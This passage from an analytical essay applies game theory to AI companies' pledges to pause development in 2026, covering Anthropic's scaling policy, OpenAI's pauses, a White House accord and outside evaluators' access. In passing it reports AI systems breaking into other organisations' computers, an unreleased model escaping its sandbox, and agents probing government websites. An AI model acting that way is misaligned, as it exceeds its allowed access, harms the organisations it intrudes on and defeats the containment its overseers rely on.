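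The measures available now are more modest. Congress could require earlier notice of covert operations, and the government could write respect for sovereignty into the rules its AI systems follow. Some measures could backfire. For example, a promise to use AI-designed weapons only in self-defence might suggest that such weapons were nearly complete.

Patell and Guest think that modest measures may still be enough to keep a rival from attacking, because the rival is unlikely to be certain of the worst. If B sees a 50 per cent chance that a decisive advantage is possible, a 60 per cent chance that A would get it first and a 50 per cent chance that A would then use it against B, the overall risk is 15 per cent, below the 20 per cent at which B would attack. If B became certain of the first two, A would have to bring the third chance down from 50 to 20 per cent.

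The reassurance may also need to last only until B catches up. Suppose there is a 4 per cent chance each year that A gets leaders who would break its promise. The risk is 18 per cent over five years, which B would accept, but 34 per cent over ten years, which would lead B to attack.

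## Company pledges to pause AI development

An AI company that stops training new models gives its rivals a chance to overtake it, much as a party that quits a war of attrition leaves the prize to its opponent. But in the attrition model, every party loses something each month it stays in. An AI company may instead earn money while it competes, as a few firms did in the experiment by Oprea and colleagues.

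Suppose company A spends 4 a month developing its next AI system, and the system brings in 8 a month that would otherwise go to rivals. A then gains 4 a month by staying in the race, so it would stay even if it knew that its rivals would never quit. If every company is in the same position, the model predicts that nobody quits. A company losing money can also stay in as long as investors cover its losses. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, raised $81 billion in November 2026 in the largest initial public offering on record, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026).

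### What could make racing costly

The calculation changes if racing can cause an accident that hurts the whole industry, for instance by driving away customers or prompting new restrictions. Suppose A has one rival, B, and each company that races adds a 1 per cent chance a month of an accident that would cost each of them 300. Each company that races then costs itself and its rival an average of 3 a month each. The table shows the average monthly results, with A's first in each cell.

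| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | 0, 0 | −3, 1 |
| A races | 1, −3 | −2, −2 |

A does better by 1 if it races, whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both race and lose money, although they would do better if both paused.

A would pause alone if the accident cost it more than 400, because its own racing would then cost it more than the 4 it gains. Liability could raise A's cost above 400 by making it pay for harm to outsiders. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause through a lack of reasonable care, even if they have complied with AI laws. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agrees in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, but thinks liability is not enough on its own. One reason may be that a company cannot pay out more than it is worth. If A were worth 350, a catastrophe that did 10,000 of damage would cost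 it only 350, so it would still gain by racing.

Accidents have already happened. Between July and September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google each disclosed that their AI systems had broken into other organisations' computers, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. The best-known victim was Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

### Pledges that a company can change

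In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause training if it could not keep up with the necessary safety procedures, regardless of what its rivals did. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, required it in that case "to temporarily pause training of more powerful models". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described this as a public commitment. In an online discussion, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one participant recalled Anthropic employees saying more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company to the mast, as Odysseus's crew bound him.

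Anthropic could release itself from its pledge to pause AI development by rewriting its policy, and it did so in February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for Version 3.0: its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, governments had been slow to act, and no single company could achieve some of the safeguards that more capable models would need. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* adds that Anthropic expected to fall behind less responsible companies if it slowed down alone. The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, since doing so could trigger a costly pause. The example predicts this change, because A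 loses 3 a month by pausing alone and only 2 by racing. The new policy sets public goals that Anthropic calls "nonbinding", so the main penalty for missing one is embarrassment.

OpenAI paused after safety problems had emerged. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the company stopped some of its frontier training and moved resources to safety because an unreleased model had escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. OpenAI's account, *Path to Astra* (September 2026), says that the company stopped one type of training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned run until 28 August. In September, OpenAI paused the training of its latest models after its agents had probed US government websites, and said it would resume once it was confident it had additional safeguards (Associated Press, *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest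 Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...*, September 2026). On 28 September it halted the rollout of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because its researchers had raised safety concerns.

Anthropic announced on 30 November that it was delaying the pretraining of its next model, the long first stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. No incident prompted the delay. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, the company also paused the general release of new frontier models and said it would wait 14 days before using a newly trained model in research on future ones. Safety research is exempt from the wait.

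Estimates of how far this delay set Anthropic back depend on what is measured. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) used a forecasting model and estimated that dangerous capabilities would arrive only two or three days later, since Anthropic's other research continues during the delay. He thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect. He expects a larger effect from the 14-day wait, which would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks if Anthropic applied it throughout the period in which AI takes over that research. These estimates are medians of very uncertain forecasts.

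The delay is also fairly weak evidence that Anthropic would hold back when it mattered. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, the prospectus Anthropic filed in October had already disclosed a delay of more than a month to protect the new model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. A company that cared only about winning would want to protect them too. Suppose a cautious company would accept such a delay nine times in ten, and a company that cared only about winning would do so six times in ten. A rival that thought the two equally likely should then raise its estimate that Anthropic is cautious from 50 to only 60 per cent.

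Anthropic may have sacrificed more in an earlier decision. Tech Trenches cites a post in which Amodei said the company had held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026 and had probably given up much of a several-month lead.

### Conditional and matched pledges

In June 2026 Anthropic pledged to pause AI development on the condition that every rival did the same. Tech Trenches dismisses this as "a pledge that never has to be kept", arguing that at least one rival will always refuse. The criticism is persuasive, since such a promise requires nothing of a company until the others act, and any one rival can block the pause by refusing, like a party with a veto in peace talks.

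Conditional promises to pause can be useful if all the important companies make them. If companies A and B have each promised to pause when the other does, they can agree on a date, and neither has to risk pausing alone. Until they set a date, both can keep developing AI without breaking their promises.

A joint pause also has to deter secret racing. In the example, a company that races secretly gains 1 a month until its rival notices. If both then race again, the company that cheated loses 2 a month. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance each month that the competition ends, for whatever reason. The company comes out ahead only if its rival takes at least 11 months to notice. If the chance is 25 per cent, four months is enough. Companies therefore need to detect cheating faster when they think the competition may end soon.

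In a joint pause, being able to restart development easily is helpful, because each company has a reason not to cheat if the other would resume at once in response. The same ability makes a unilateral pause less convincing.

So far, the companies have matched each other on inspection but not on pausing. In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei proposed that companies give outside evaluators employee-like access, that democratic governments and industry jointly govern the pace of AI, and that the United States seek coordination with China on safety. Anthropic committed to this access regardless of what others did (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match this commitment.

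A company can admit evaluators without falling far behind rivals that do not, which may be why OpenAI agreed so quickly. But the details were contentious, and Anthropic and OpenAI both sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*.

### The White House accord and proposed laws

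In the example, a penalty of more than 1 a month for racing would make pausing the better choice for each company, whatever the other did. President Trump and leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026, but it contains no such penalty. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* lists the companies as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. The heads of Microsoft and the chipmaker AMD attended the meeting with Trump but did not sign.

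The signatories agreed to monitor their models' abilities and behaviour, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, work with an independent external auditor or evaluator, and put a committee of independent directors in charge of oversight. The accord is voluntary, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that it neither appoints a common auditor nor prescribes a testing method. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." None of the accord's four parts requires a company to slow down.

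The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the accord as saying that it may eventually make sense to write these steps into law. That could matter to a careful company, because a law would make its rivals pay for audits too.

Amodei's November essay goes further. He wants the government to be able to block the training or release of models that pose an unacceptable risk. He also wants every leading company to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to improve later ones. The aim is to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors without human involvement. Lifland estimates that such a wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. These estimates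 assume that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model.

Existing law makes some of Anthropic's statements more credible. Tech Trenches is scornful of the delay but accepts that Anthropic probably did postpone something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. But securities law, which punishes companies for misleading investors, does not penalize a decision to resume training.

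### What outsiders can check

Model releases are public, but very few people can see whether a company is training a model. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date for pretraining, and Tech Trenches expects no outsider to see the new run begin.

Satellites and electricity records can show that a data centre is busy, but not what it is doing. A company that pauses training can use the freed chips to serve customers or run experiments. Suppose its data centres have a 90 per cent chance of running at full power during a pause and a 95 per cent chance otherwise. An observer who thought a pause was 50 per cent likely, and then saw full power use, should lower that estimate only to 49 per cent.

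Companies could declare what their chips are doing and let inspectors check a random sample. Suppose a company declares 100,000 chips and says that none is training a new model. If half of them were, checking ten chips would almost certainly reveal it. If only 1 per cent were, inspectors would have to check about 300 chips for a 95 per cent chance of finding one. Large training runs are therefore much easier to catch than the small experiments that lead to better algorithms. The method works only if inspectors can recognise training, and it misses any chips the company has not declared.

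The equipment for such checks is not ready. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) describes six largely independent methods, including security features built into chips, monitoring devices attached to them and whistleblower programmes. According to the paper, many of the technologies have yet to be built or tested against determined cheating. A pause agreed this year would have to rely mostly on people to check compliance.

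In October 2026 Anthropic gave six employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, office space and access to internal systems. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture. Reuters reports that Anthropic cannot veto their findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially. Companies still choose their own evaluators and might prefer lenient ones.

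METR's earlier work at Anthropic shows that outsiders with good access can correct a company's account of itself. Over about 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October, METR's researchers studied internal data and interviewed staff. They concluded that Anthropic's public risk report from August understated how much the company's progress had sped up, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). But the investigation took almost twice as long as the six-week delay Anthropic later announced, so evaluators who started from scratch might not finish before such a pause ended, though those already inside should be quicker.

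The public and rival companies have to take much of this on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions, saying the details could show others how to go faster. Arms inspections face much the same difficulty.

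*Audits of risk.* A pledge to pause when a model becomes too dangerous is even harder to check, because people who see the same evidence may disagree about the danger. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Lifland would rather limit the computing power that companies spend on AI research than block models that fail a safety test. Inspectors could measure computing power more objectively, though they would still have to tell research from other uses.

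### Reasons for rejecting a slowdown

Even Amodei, who wants slower AI development, calls stopping it "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that AI will bring great benefits, and that companies can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed that last point. He puts the American lead over Chinese models at no more than 6 to 12 months in most cases, so a longer American pause could let China take the lead.

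Lifland starts from the same short lead and reaches the opposite conclusion. He thinks making the risk very small will take many years of slower progress, far more than the lead allows, so the United States should pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international slowdown. If China refused, he would have the United States resume as slowly as it could without losing. This plan depends on the American government noticing in time that the talks had failed, and on the United States not losing its lead during the pause.

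Mowshowitz asks Amodei to say whether he would want a pause that included everyone. The answer matters because a verified agreement with China could address the objection about authoritarian states, but not the objection that a pause delays the benefits. Amodei went into AI hoping it would speed up medical research, and if he is right about its promise, a pause would delay treatments and some patients would die waiting for them.

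Other critics distrust those who would enforce a slowdown. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, objects that Amodei has a plan for controlling AI but none for controlling the officials who could switch it off. He also argues that strict rules favour large companies that can afford many lawyers, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). This is a good reason to be wary when leading companies ask for regulation, because the rules may protect them from new competitors. The argument applies less to the proposed waiting period, which would mainly restrict companies with the most capable models.

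### Statements and costs

The table compares the main steps. The entries on how each could end assume that no new law intervenes.

| Step | What the companies gave up | For how long | Who could check | How it could end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's promise to pause, 2023 | Nothing unless its safeguards fell behind | Until February 2026 | Mainly Anthropic | Anthropic rewrote it |
| OpenAI's August pause | Some training, including its largest planned run | Two weeks for one type of training; until 28 August for the largest run | Mainly OpenAI | OpenAI resumed |
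| OpenAI's September pause | Training of its latest models, and the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra | No fixed period | Anyone for the rollout, mainly OpenAI for training | OpenAI decides |
| White House accord, September | No development time | No fixed period | Evaluators the companies choose | A company stops complying |
| Anthropic's access for METR, October | Some secrecy | No fixed period | METR, subject to redactions | Anthropic withdraws access |
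| Anthropic's November delay | Pretraining time and general releases | At least six weeks for pretraining | Anyone for releases, mainly Anthropic for training | Anthropic decides |

Holding back a release is the easiest of these steps to check, but it may do little to slow the race. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* reports that Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026. Employees who used the most capable one estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive. These estimates are informal and may be much too high, but they show how an unreleased model may still help build the next one.

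According to The Indian Express, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI (also known as xAI) supported Amodei's call in September for a slowdown, while Trump and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, rejected it. Google then released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker. METR found that scores for Anthropic's models had been rising about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a margin of error from 1.5 to 2.8. Most of that period came before Amodei's call, so the figure does not show that Anthropic ignored it, and it is too early to tell whether the November delay has slowed the company down.

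On this evidence, the leading companies do not meet the stopping condition. Anthropic and OpenAI accepted real delays, but each kept the right to decide when to resume, and Amodei says he expects more from continuing than from stopping. Nobody has been able to test the holding condition, because the companies have never all stopped at once. Their public support for a slowdown suggests that several of them believe the race is moving too fast. In the example, A and B could both believe this and still race, because each would lose another 1 a month by pausing alone.
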